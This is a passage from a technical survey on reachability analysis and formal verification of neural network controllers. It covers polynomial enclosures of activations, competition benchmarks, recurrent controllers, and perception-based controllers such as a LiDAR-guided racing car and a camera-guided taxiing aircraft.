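| Centre line of the linear bounds | 0.816z | 0.055 |
| Taylor polynomial at zero, degree 3 | z − z³/3 | 0.095 |
| Bernstein polynomial, degree 3 | 0.812z − 0.051z³ | 0.063 |
| Cubic fitted to the whole interval | 0.973z − 0.215z³ | 0.005 |

The Taylor polynomial is less accurate than a straight line on this interval, but more accurate on [−0.5, 0.5], where its error is 0.004 and the best line's error is 0.009.

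A *Bernstein polynomial* of degree d is a weighted sum of a function's values at d + 1 evenly spaced points. On the interval [0, 1], the value at k/d has the weight C(d, k) xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. The cubic in the table uses the values of tanh at −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1.

Huang and colleagues apply this construction to the whole network at once. They require only that the network be *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that some constant L limits how fast the output can change with the input. The method can therefore handle networks that mix activation functions. To turn the polynomial into an enclosure, they need to bound its error, which they do in two ways.

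The first error bound comes from the theory of Bernstein polynomials. For one input, the error is at most L times the width of the interval divided by 2√d. In the example, this gives 0.577, about nine times the true error of 0.063. The second method samples the error at many points and uses Lipschitz constants for the network and the polynomial to cover the gaps. With 201 samples on [−1, 1], the gaps add about 0.009, which gives a bound of 0.072. Huang and colleagues report approximations comparable to or better than those of Verisig and another tool, Sherlock, but with longer running times.

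The number of evaluations this method needs grows with the number of inputs. A polynomial of degree 3 in each input requires 256 evaluations for a network with four inputs and 16.8 million for one with twelve. POLAR, which combines Bernstein polynomials with Taylor models, avoids this growth by approximating each neuron's activation function separately, which has only one input however many states the plant has.

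CORA also works through the network layer by layer, using polynomial zonotopes, and can automatically refine its approximations of individual neurons. It can use a parabola for ReLU, but for tanh on an interval centred on zero, a parabola would be no more accurate than a line, because the squared term bends the same way on both sides of zero while tanh bends in opposite directions. A cubic term helps, as the last row of the table shows. But degrees multiply from layer to layer, so cubics reach degree nine after two layers and 27 after three, and a tool has to limit the degree and move the remaining terms into the error.

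In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) enclose the activation function's curve with quadratic inequalities in the unit's input z and output y. For ReLU, the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 are exact, since the last one forces y to be 0 or z. For tanh, they fit candidate inequalities to sample points on and off the curve and keep only those they can prove for the whole interval. They prove them by writing suitable expressions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. This method requires polynomials, so they replace tanh with a polynomial and an error margin.

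The method then combines the inequalities for all the neurons in one *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. Khalife and colleagues apply the method to feedforward networks without a plant.

### Scaling, clipping and other layers

A controller usually needs some arithmetic before and after the network. If this arithmetic is linear, the tool can treat it as an extra layer without adding error. For example, the unicycle's commands are the network's outputs minus 20, so the tool can subtract 20 from the last layer's biases instead.

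The cruise control network takes five inputs: the set speed of 30, the time gap of 1.4, the following car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. An added first layer computes all five from the six-component state. The set speed and time gap are constants, so the layer produces them with zero weights and fixed offsets. It computes the other three with weights of 1 and −1.

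Clipping a command to the limits of an actuator is not linear, but two ReLU units can represent it. For limits of −1 and 1,

clip(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

If z is below −1, both units output 0 and the result is −1. If z is between −1 and 1, only the first unit is active and the result is z. If z is above 1, the two units differ by 2 and the result is 1. NNV has a similar clipping function as a built-in activation and can analyse it exactly. The docking benchmark replaces hard clipping with tanh, which bounds the command smoothly but rules out exact encodings.

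CartPole's controller takes the sine and cosine of the pole's angle as inputs instead of the angle itself, so a tool must enclose two more nonlinear functions before it analyzes the network's first layer.

CROWN-Reach accepts more than the fully connected layers used in most of these examples. According to Sasaki and colleagues, its underlying library handles residual blocks and user-defined operators. A *residual block* adds its input to the output of a few layers, y = x + g(x). This sum has the same form as the discrete-time plant x⁺ = x + 0.5u, and linear bounds suit both because they keep part of the relation between the two terms.

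Li and colleagues describe a verifier that uses the same approach and also supports convolutions, maxima, softmax and division. They note that even transformers, the networks behind large language models, fit its input format. But a verifier can accept a layer without producing useful bounds for it. Transformers multiply computed values together, and if two factors each range over [−1, 1], any linear lower bound on their product is at most −1 when both factors are 0, and any linear upper bound is at least 1, although the true product is 0. Only splitting can narrow this gap.

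None of the competition's benchmark descriptions mentions a controller with residual blocks or convolutional layers, so the published results do not cover closed-loop verification of such controllers.

### Size limits

Sasaki and colleagues call the competition's networks "fairly simple". Each has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The airplane benchmark has the most inputs (12) and the most commands (6). The VerticalCAS networks have nine outputs, but these are scores that together determine one advisory. The table gives the published layer sizes.

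| Benchmark | Hidden layers | Activation | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 of 25 | ReLU | 2 | 1 |
| Cruise control | 5 of 20 | ReLU | 5 | 1 |
| VerticalCAS, each of nine networks | 5 of 20 | ReLU | 3 | 9 |
| Navigation | 2 of 64 | ReLU, tanh at the output | 4 | 2 |
| Attitude control | 3 of 64 | sigmoid | 6 | 3 |
| Quadrotor | 3 of 64 | sigmoid | 12 | 3 |
| Airplane | 100, 100 and 20 | ReLU | 12 | 6 |
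| TORA, stay in a box | 3 of 100 | ReLU | 4 | 1 |
| Unicycle | 1 of 500 | ReLU | 4 | 2 |
| Docking | 2 of 256 | tanh | 4 | 2 |

The docking controller has the most hidden neurons in the table, and no tool has verified it. The unicycle controller is the largest network in the table that tools have verified in closed loop.

Networks analysed without a plant model can be far larger than the docking network, which has about 67,600 parameters, not counting its scaling layers. By 2020, NNV could check whether small changes to an image would alter the output of VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each.

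These figures measure different tasks. A robustness check passes one small set of images through the network once and only has to show that the correct class keeps the highest score. Its bounds on the scores can be loose as long as the correct class's range does not overlap the others. A closed-loop tool has to enclose the network's command tightly enough to predict the plant's motion, and it then feeds the predicted states back into the network. If each control period widened the enclosure by only 10% relative to the true set, the enclosure would be about 117 times too wide after the unicycle's 50 periods. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this repeated interaction makes CartPole hard, since its controller acts every 0.02 s and a 10 s run therefore has 500 periods.

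The network is often not the main source of error either. CLIPPER can split either a neuron's input range or a state, but on the competition's benchmarks it never split a neuron's input range because, according to Akinwande and colleagues, most of the looseness came from their bounds on the plant. Making such a network smaller might therefore help little. The result doesn't show how the tools would perform on a controller ten times larger, where neurons could become the bottleneck.

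Docking may be different. Sasaki and colleagues also report that CORA's enclosure blows up over time, although the simulated runs look stable. The nonlinear specification does not affect the motion, so it cannot be the only difficulty. Since the plant is linear, much of the growth probably comes from enclosing the tanh network and from losing part of the relation between state and command.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

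Two networks can compute almost the same command and still differ in how tightly a tool can bound them. An undecided ReLU unit with inputs in [−r, r] leaves a gap of 0.5r between its linear bounds, and the next layer multiplies this gap by the size of the unit's outgoing weight. Two units with outgoing weights of 10 and −10 can nearly cancel in the command but still add 10r to the gap if the tool bounds them separately. Training on individual states does not directly penalise such pairs.

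The navigation benchmark tests whether a different kind of training makes a controller easier to verify. A robot starts in a square with sides of 0.2 around the point (3, 3), must stay out of the square [1, 2] × [1, 2], and must be in a goal square around the origin after 6 s. The benchmark has two controllers of the same size. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The second was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states, and its weights were updated based on the whole set. The times below, in seconds, are from 2026.

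| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 | 22.5 |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result | 32.6 |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the second controller, largely because it had to split the initial set recursively for the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the second. It was only six times faster on the second, perhaps because it analyses the pieces in parallel.

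Akinwande and colleagues also found, in discrete time, that CORA and CLIPPER took less time on a controller trained on sets than on the one it was compared with. CORA's time fell from 265.1 to 7.4 s and CLIPPER's from 865.1 to 105.5 s. Two other tools, immrax and CROWN-Reach, were inconclusive on both controllers.

The experiment compares only two networks, which may steer the robot along different paths. A path that stays farther from the obstacle would be easier to verify even with equally loose bounds. Sasaki and colleagues do not say whether the second controller performs worse in other ways, such as using more energy. Still, three tools with different methods either verified the second controller faster than the first or verified only the second, so the benefit does not depend on one kind of set.

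Some tools can supply the training signal themselves, because their bounds are differentiable functions of the network's weights. A training program can compute how each weight affects the width of an enclosure and adjust the weights to shrink it. Sasaki and colleagues report that immrax has been used to train networks with robustness guarantees in the closed loop, and Li and colleagues describe similar uses of their verifier.

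A controller described as robust still has to be verified. The double pendulum benchmark has a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the first, while CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found that the second violates its specification. The second controller's specification has a narrower permitted range and covers a shorter time, so the results cannot be used to rank the controllers.

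## Why do most tools stop at feedforward controllers, and what has been done for controllers with memory?

The controllers in the previous section compute each command from the present input alone. A *recurrent controller* also carries a list of numbers, its *hidden state* h, from one reading to the next. In the simplest kind, a recurrent layer updates this memory and a weighted sum turns it into the command:

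h_t = ReLU(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b) and u_t = W_u h_t.

W_h, W_x and W_u are weight matrices, and b is a list of offsets. Because h_(t−1) depends on earlier readings, the command depends on the whole history of inputs.

Memory helps when the sensors do not report the whole state. A controller that receives only the angle of a pole cannot tell from one reading whether the pole is rising or falling, but it can from two. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, cite PID control as an example of a controller that uses memory without a neural network. PID is a standard method that keeps a running total of past errors. An engineer can sometimes avoid recurrence by giving a feedforward network the last few readings as inputs, but the loop then needs extra plant states to store them, as it does for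 delayed commands.

In 2023, the established closed-loop tools, including Verisig, JuliaReach, ReachNN, POLAR and CORA, together handled linear, nonlinear and hybrid plants, but all of them required a feedforward controller. This restriction still seems to apply to the main tools in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues define the competition's systems as plants whose command is the output of a feedforward network. A tool could accept systems outside the benchmarks, but their descriptions of the four participating tools don't mention any controller with memory.

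NNV has supported analysing recurrent networks on their own since 2023, which is a different task from verifying them in a closed loop. It can prove, for instance, that small changes to a sequence of inputs do not affect which speaker a network recognises. For such a proof, the user specifies the set of possible inputs in advance. In a closed loop, every input after the first depends on the controller's earlier commands, so the tool has to compute the possible inputs at each step.

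### How memory loosens an enclosure

A plant with one state and a controller with one memory unit are enough to show the difficulty:

h_t = ReLU(0.5h_(t−1) + x_t), u_t = −h_t and x_(t+1) = x_t + 0.5u_t.

The memory starts at h_0 = 0, and x₁ lies in [1, 2]. We can write the run in terms of the starting state as follows.

| Reading | Plant state | Memory after the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | x₁ |
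| 2 | 0.5x₁ | x₁ |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5x₁ |
| 4 | −0.25x₁ | 0 |

At the third reading, the plant state is exactly 0 in every run. If a tool knows the exact range of each quantity at the second reading, [0.5, 1] for x₂ and [1, 2] for h₂, but not which values belong together, it computes the range of x₃ = x₂ − 0.5h₂ as [0.5 − 1, 1 − 0.5] = [−0.5, 0.5]. The lower end combines the plant state of the run from x₁ = 1 with the memory of the run from x₁ = 2. A tool that tracks which values belong together within each step, but not between readings, narrows the range only to [−0.25, 0.25].

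Even the exact plant state is not enough to predict what a recurrent controller will do next. All runs are at 0 at the third reading, but their memories range from 0.5 to 1 after the update, so the plant states are spread over [−0.5, −0.25] at the fourth reading. Runs that meet at one state would stay together under a feedforward controller, as long as nothing disturbs the plant. For a recurrent controller, the tool therefore has to enclose the pair (x, h), the plant state together with the memory.

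A tool's overestimate can also grow over time because the controller's memory carries it from one step to the next. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, a and b, that lie between 0 and 1 at every step. (LTL is linear temporal logic, a relative of signal temporal logic.) A feedforward layer computes p = ReLU(b − a) and q = ReLU(a + b), and the memory is z_t = ReLU(p − q + z_(t−1)), starting from 0. Since p never exceeds q, the memory stays at 0. A tool that uses only ranges finds p in [0, 1] and q in [0, 2], so it allows p − q to be as large as 1, and its upper bound on the memory rises by 1 at every step.

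### Treating the memory as part of the plant

A recurrent controller becomes feedforward if the plant stores its memory. In the first example, let m be a new plant state that holds the old memory. The network receives x and m, and returns the command u and the new memory v:

v = ReLU(0.5m + x) and u = −v.

The plant then has two states, with x⁺ = x + 0.5u and m⁺ = v. This is a linear discrete-time plant with a feedforward controller, so a tool that accepts such loops could in principle analyse it without new theory. Zonotopes give the exact answer in this example. Starting from x₁ = 1.5 + 0.5β with β in [−1, 1], at the second reading x₂ = 0.75 + 0.25β and h₂ = 1.5 + 0.5β. Both contain the same β, so x₂ − 0.5h₂ = 0. Hosseini and colleagues base their method on the same kind of map, from the current state and memory to the next state and memory.

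A similar construction works for a continuous-time plant with sample-and-hold. To change the memory from m to v over one control period T, the network can output w = (v − m)/T, and the plant gets the extra equation dm/dt = w. Since w is constant over the period, the stored value after time T is m + (v − m) = v. The construction fails for a tool that models continuous feedback, such as immrax, because the network would keep recomputing w as m changes, and the model would then describe a different controller.

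Controllers with memory are hard to verify mostly because they make the problem much larger. A controller with 64 memory units raises the pendulum's state count from 2 to 66, whereas the largest plant in the competition has 12 states. The tool must also tightly bound all 64 new memory values, not just the torque. Methods whose computation grows exponentially with the number of network inputs become unusable with far fewer memory units. With 16 memory units added to the pendulum, ReachNN's cubic polynomials would need about 69 billion evaluations of the network instead of 16.

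Memory has less effect on splitting the initial set. The memory usually starts at a known value, so the initial set is still two-dimensional and does not need to be split along the memory coordinates. At any later time, however, the pairs of pendulum state and memory that can be reached form at most a two-dimensional surface in a 66-dimensional space. A box around this surface consists almost entirely of pairs that cannot be reached, so the choice of set matters even more than for feedforward controllers.

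Researchers may also have had little reason to verify recurrent controllers, since the shared benchmarks contain none. In 2018, Tuncali and colleagues expected their approach to extend to recurrent controllers, but with more complex solver queries. They left this to future work.

### Unrolling

The oldest closed-loop method covered here, from *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019), removes the recurrence by copying the network. It replaces a recurrent network that has received n inputs with a feedforward network that takes all n inputs at once and has one layer for each memory update, plus an output layer. The two networks return the same command for any sequence of n inputs.

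The early layers have to carry the later inputs forward to the layers that use them. The units that carry them must pass values on unchanged, because a ReLU would set negative ones to 0. Akintunde and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. "Input on start" multiplies every input by its weights in the first layer and carries the results, while "input on demand" carries the raw inputs and multiplies each one at the layer where it is used. For a controller with 2 inputs and 16 memory units, an unrolling over eight readings has a first layer of 8 × 16 = 128 values with input on start, but only 16 + 7 × 2 = 30 with input on demand.

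In a closed loop, the first command needs an unrolling of length one, the second an unrolling of length two, and so on. Eight steps therefore require 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 memory updates in the encoding, although the real controller performs only eight. Akintunde and colleagues encode the unrolled controller and the plant as a mixed-integer linear program. When the number of steps increased from one to eight, the program grew from 273 variables to 4,970 with input on demand and to 11,130 with input on start.

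They tested the method on a pendulum that starts up to π/64 radians (about 3 degrees) to the right of upright, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.3 that carries it further right. The controller had 16 ReLU memory units and could apply a force of −1 or 1. The specification required the pendulum to be no more than a given angle to the left of upright after n steps. They checked this for n from 1 to 8 and for four angles. When n was 4 or more, input on demand was faster at every angle. It never took longer than 32 s in any of the tests, while input on start took up to 693 s.

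In one case, the tool found a run that violates the specification after three steps. The pendulum started upright and at rest, but the controller pushed left at every step and let it fall. All these results apply to a ReLU network that Akintunde and colleagues used in place of the original plant, because the program accepts only piecewise linear functions.

### Encoding each memory update once

The repeated copies are unnecessary because the memory at one step already contains everything the controller retains from earlier steps. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) therefore makes the memory a variable of the program. The constraints for h_t, the memory at step t, refer to h_(t−1), so each update appears only once and eight steps need eight updates instead of 36.

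Hosseini and colleagues add bound propagation to this encoding. Their tool first computes ranges for the state and memory at every step. If these ranges prove the specification, the tool stops. Otherwise, it uses them to remove 0-or-1 variables from the program. In their example with inputs a and b, the sum a + b is never negative, so q equals a + b and needs no 0-or-1 variable. Solving the program then proves that the memory stays at 0, which the ranges alone could not prove.

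They compared the three approaches on Lunar Lander, a reinforcement learning task in which a spacecraft must land between two flags in uncertain wind. The controller had two recurrent layers of 32 units. It received the craft's position and angle and whether each leg was touching the ground, but not its velocity. The specification limited the craft's angle after a given number of steps. The table gives the range of times, in seconds, over three limits.

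| Steps | Unrolling | Each update once | Each update once, with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

At five steps, the combined method was 150 to 170 times faster than unrolling, mostly because it encoded each update only once. Hosseini and colleagues say that adding the bounds gives a speed-up of about ten times at the later steps, but their own figures show 1.3 to 4.1 times from step 4 onwards. The ranges alone were enough to give an answer only in the first three steps. After that, they were too loose, and the tool had to solve the program.

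Verification times still rise steeply with the horizon. In another experiment, two or four agents had to move to a set of landmarks, and each agent's controller had two recurrent layers of eight units. The time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, up to the maximum of nine. As in the earlier work on the pendulum, the plants were piecewise linear approximations, so the results do not necessarily hold for the original equations.

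### Bounding the memory for all steps at once

A tool can avoid following the memory step by step by inferring an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In the example with one memory unit, suppose x_t never exceeds 2. The memory h_t starts at 0, and an old value of at most 4 gives a new value of at most 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, so h_t never exceeds 4. The tool can then drop the recurrence and treat the old memory as an unknown input m between 0 and 4. This turns the controller into a small feedforward network whose size does not depend on the number of steps.

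But the invariant discards the link between memory and plant state. With x₂ in [0.5, 1], the next state is 0.5x₂ − 0.25m, so the tool obtains [−0.75, 0.5] for x₃. This is wider than the result from separate ranges, because the invariant allows memory values that no run has at that step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier work on recurrent networks without a plant. For those networks, invariant inference scales better than unrolling, but accumulated overestimates can leave the result inconclusive.

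An invariant can also cover the plant state x and the controller's memory h together, as a set of pairs (x, h) that the closed loop never leaves. Hosseini and colleagues use such sets to prove that properties hold for unlimited time, including for controllers that balance a pole on a cart.

### Star sets and shared coefficients

Star sets can track a recurrent network's memory from step to step without unrolling the network or replacing the memory with a fixed bound. NNV uses this approach for recurrent networks on their own, outside a control loop. At each step, it takes one star set for the old memory and another for the new input, applies the weights to both exactly, and adds the results. It then splits or relaxes the undecided ReLU units, as it would in a feedforward network, to get a star set for the new memory.

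When there is no plant, the inputs at different steps are often independent, so each one has its own coefficients. In a closed loop, the new plant state and the old memory come from the same starting state, so they need to share coefficients. In the example, a shared coefficient gives exactly 0 for x₃, while separate coefficients for x₂ and h₂ would again give [−0.5, 0.5]. A closed-loop version therefore has to track which coefficients two sets share.

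### Exact closed-loop analysis with hybrid zonotopes

Zhang and Xu build this sharing into their method for recurrent networks in a closed loop. They use hybrid zonotopes, whose binary coefficients (−1 or 1) keep the pieces of a set separate. They also model the plant as a recurrent network and combine it with the controller into one network whose output becomes its next input.

For a chosen set of starting states, the algorithm does the following at each reading:

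1. It takes the layer's set of old memories and the set of values arriving from the layer before. Both sets descend from the same starting states, so it merges their common coefficients and constraints. Only pairs that belong to the same run remain. At the first reading this step is unnecessary, because all memories are zero.
2. It applies the layer's weights and offsets, which is exact.
3. It computes a range for the input of each ReLU unit with CROWN, a fast method for linear bounds. A loose range does not make the final set less exact, but may leave more units undecided.
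4. It adds the graph of each ReLU. Each undecided unit brings one new coefficient that can only be −1 or 1, four ordinary coefficients and three constraints.
5. After the last layer, it obtains the next plant state and joins it to the starting state.

The result is the set of all pairs (x₁, x_t), which Zhang and Xu call a *state-pair set*. Suppose x₁ in the example above can lie anywhere in [−1, 2]. If x₁ is positive, x₃ is 0 as before. If x₁ is negative, the memory stays at 0, the controller does nothing and x₃ equals x₁. The pairs (x₁, x₃) therefore form two line segments, one from (−1, −1) to (0, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The ReLU unit can be active or inactive at each of the two readings, so the set needs two coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. Two of their four combinations describe one segment each, and the other two allow only the point (0, 0).

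A state-pair set can be used to reason both forward and backward in time. Restricting x₁ to [1, 2] gives the forward reachable set, which is the single point 0. Restricting x₃ to values of at most −0.5 gives the *backward reachable set*, [−1, −0.5], which contains every starting state that leads there. If a safety proof fails, the backward set shows which starting states cause the failure.

To prove safety over T readings, the tool checks whether the reachable set touches the unsafe set at each reading after the first. Each check is a mixed-integer linear program that becomes harder to solve as the number of two-valued coefficients grows, so Zhang and Xu let the user limit how many it uses. They score each undecided unit with input range [α, β] by the area of its triangle relaxation, −αβ/2. A unit with range [−1, 2] scores 1, and one with range [−0.1, 3] scores 0.15. The units with the highest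 scores across all layers and readings keep their exact graphs, and the rest use the triangle relaxation. The result is exact if the limit is at least the number of undecided units.

Their main experiment uses two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four states (two positions and two velocities) and a reading every 0.1 s. They trained a recurrent network with 4 memory units to imitate the carts and another with 8 to imitate a model predictive controller. There were 3 undecided units by the second reading, 5 by the third, 6 by the fourth and 9 by the fifth. A limit of 9 gave the exact sets, and a limit of 2 gave larger sets that contained them. They also computed which starting states lead to a small unsafe region at the fifth reading and traced the resulting runs.

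This experiment covers only four steps, or 0.4 s of motion, and Zhang and Xu report no running times. With nine two-valued coefficients, there are at most 512 combinations to consider, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger controllers or longer runs.

The method is exact for ReLU networks but requires an approximation for other activation functions. It also works only in discrete time. Its main limitation is that the plant model is a trained network, and Zhang and Xu do not bound the difference between that network and the carts' equations. The computed sets are therefore exact only for the network.

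The model as written also has a more basic problem because the plant network receives only the command and its memory starts at zero. The initial positions and velocities can therefore affect the next state only through the first command. If two carts start at different positions but receive the same first command, the model gives them the same next state, which is wrong for real carts. Zhang and Xu say the method extends easily to other initial memories, which could fix this if the memory depended on the initial state. They also assume a ReLU at the output, which would make negative velocities impossible. Their unsafe region includes negative velocities, so the experiment presumably used a linear output.

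They say that the method could be extended to nonlinear plant models, which would avoid the need for a learned plant. They also describe their theorem as the first to give both forward and backward reachable sets for closed-loop recurrent networks. In their survey of earlier work, they list the unrolling method of Akintunde and colleagues under networks outside a closed loop, although the pendulum experiment was a closed loop. Much of the other research on closed-loop recurrent controllers concerns conditions for stability.

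### How far the closed-loop results reach

The largest controllers and longest horizons in these reachability experiments are modest.

| Work | Recurrent units in the controller | Plant | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | 16 | Pendulum, replaced by a ReLU network | 8 |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 64, in two layers | Lunar Lander, piecewise linear approximation | 10 |
| Zhang and Xu | 8 | Two carts, replaced by a recurrent network | 4 |

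For comparison, several tools have verified the competition's unicycle, whose feedforward controller has 500 units, over 50 control periods. The comparison is only rough, partly because the unicycle results from CORA and JuliaReach enclose the motion of the original differential equation, while all the recurrent results in the table are for discrete-time approximations of the plant.

### Gated networks, transformers and continuous-time memory

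All these experiments use plain recurrent layers, which apply a ReLU to a weighted sum. Hosseini and colleagues say their framework also fits other models with memory, including long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and state-space models such as Mamba, but the only controllers with memory they test are plain recurrent ones.

An LSTM would be harder to analyse because it multiplies computed values. Its memory c follows the rule

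c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t,

where the *gates* f_t and i_t are sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new value g_t to add. The joint map of state and memory is still feedforward, but neither sigmoids nor products have an exact piecewise linear form. Linear bounds on these products can be loose, as with the products in transformers. Here the error also enters the memory, and the next step multiplies it by another uncertain gate.

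Transformers have no such hidden state and instead process a window of past inputs. With a fixed window of k readings, a transformer is a feedforward function of those readings, so the plant would need extra states to store the previous k − 1. For the quadrotor, with 12 states and a window of 10 readings, this would add 108 states. The tool would also have to bound the products inside the transformer.

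In a continuous-time recurrent network, the memory h follows its own differential equation, dh/dt = g(h, x). This equation can be added to the plant's equations, so the controller is only the layer that turns h into a command. If the network receives x continuously, the result is an ordinary nonlinear plant with a feedforward controller, which several existing tools accept. If it receives x only at readings, the plant also needs states that hold the last reading. The likely obstacle is again the number of states, which also increased NNV's running times on learned plants of a similar form.

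## What if the controller sees images or range readings instead of the state?

The controllers discussed so far receive the plant's state, or simple functions of it such as the sine of an angle, but many real controllers receive a camera image or a laser scan. The command is then u = N(h(x)), where the *observation model* h gives the sensor's reading in state x. A proof must therefore account for the readings that a set of states can produce, as well as the plant's equations and the network's weights.

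For some sensors, engineers can write the sensor model h as equations. For a camera, they can train a second network to imitate the camera. They can also leave the sensor out of the model and bound the error in the state estimate that the controller computes from the sensor's readings.

### A range scanner written as equations

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), by the team behind Verisig, uses the equations to model the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car, driving through hallways joined by right-angled turns. The car's state is its two position coordinates, speed and heading. The throttle is constant, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, and the network sets only the steering, ten times per second. The network's inputs come from a LiDAR, a scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of many laser rays.

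In a hallway of known shape, each range reading follows from the geometry. If a wall is at distance d and a ray makes an angle γ with the perpendicular to the wall, the reading is d/cos γ. Near a turn, a ray might hit any of four walls, each with its own formula, and the angles to the corners determine which formula applies. The observation model is therefore hybrid, and these angles act like guards. If a ray hits one wall from some states in a set and another wall from others, the tool has to follow both cases.

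Rays that graze a wall cause another difficulty, because a small uncertainty in the car's heading becomes a large uncertainty in the readings they give the network. Suppose the wall is 0.75 m away. For a ray that meets it head-on, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by about 0.1 mm. For a ray at 80 degrees to the perpendicular, the same turn to 81 degrees changes the reading from 4.32 to 4.79 m.

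The car started anywhere in a 20 cm wide range in the middle of the hallway and had to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s. Ivanov and colleagues trained 16 controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Each controller had two hidden layers of tanh neurons and received 21, 41 or 61 of the scanner's 1,081 rays. The team used only Verisig because they could not encode the hybrid observation model in the other tools. They split the starting range into 5 mm pieces and, if the proof failed, tried 2 mm and then 1 mm pieces.

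| Training | Neurons per layer | Rays | Verified | Average hours per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.1 |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | – |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 1.3–2.4 |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.0–1.7 |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 98 of 100 pieces | 3.3 |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – |
| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – |

Verifying a controller with 21 rays required splitting the starting range into 40 or 100 pieces, so a full proof took about 42 to 115 processor-hours, although the pieces could run in parallel. Ivanov and colleagues put the method's limit at around 40 rays. That estimate is slightly high, because two of the 100 pieces for the 41-ray controller had not finished after 24 hours, leaving 4 mm of the starting range unproved.

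Analyzing the network took only about a tenth of the time. Most of the rest was spent analyzing the car and the scanner, where the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays. How smoothly the network steered mattered more than its size. Two DDPG controllers needed smaller pieces or could not be verified, and in simulation the car took very different paths under them from nearly identical starting points.

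### What happened on the real car

Ivanov and colleagues then drove each of the twelve 21-ray controllers ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. With most reflective surfaces covered, the car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs. The verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others in 45 of 50 (90%). This is no visible difference, although Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting.

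When Ivanov and colleagues uncovered the reflective surfaces, only 76 of the 120 runs were safe. The five verified TD3 controllers each completed nine runs out of ten. Of the two verified DDPG controllers, one completed no runs and the other completed two. The cause was a sensor fault that the observation model leaves out. When a surface deflects a ray, the scanner reports open space where there is a wall. They reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays around the turn, which left one of the verified DDPG controllers safe in only 24% of runs. They could not train a controller that withstood these faults.

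Later work on the same car models sensor errors. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds uniform random noise to each of the 21 rays. This noise spreads readings around their true values, so it poorly describes a ray that misses a wall altogether. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the reflected rays as adversarial noise and uses a classifier to model them for verification.

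### A learned generator in place of the camera

A camera's image depends on the light, skid marks and whatever else is in view, as well as the camera's position, so no short formula gives the image from the position alone. A tool can't allow every possible image either, because even an image of 8 × 16 grey pixels gives the controller 128 inputs, far too many for splitting, and nearly all possible images look nothing like a runway.

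*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with the generator from a *generative adversarial network*. This method trains a generator, which draws images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. The generator G takes the plant's state x and two *latent variables* z, which stand for everything else that affects the image, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Connecting G to the controller N gives u = N(G(x, z)), an ordinary feedforward network that has a few inputs and contains the images only as values in its middle layers.

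They tested the idea on an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. The state consists of the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, with

dp/dt = 5 sin θ and dθ/dt = tan φ.

The network estimates p and θ from the image, and the fixed formula φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ converts the estimates into the steering angle. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centre line and settle near it.

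The training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200 m stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator, which draws well but does not suit most verification tools. They then trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to imitate it. To analyse the loop, they divided the states into 128 × 128 cells and did the following for each cell:

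1. They computed the range of steering angles over all states in the cell and all permitted values of z.
2. From this range and the plant's equations, they computed a box that contains every possible next state.
3. They recorded which cells the box overlaps.

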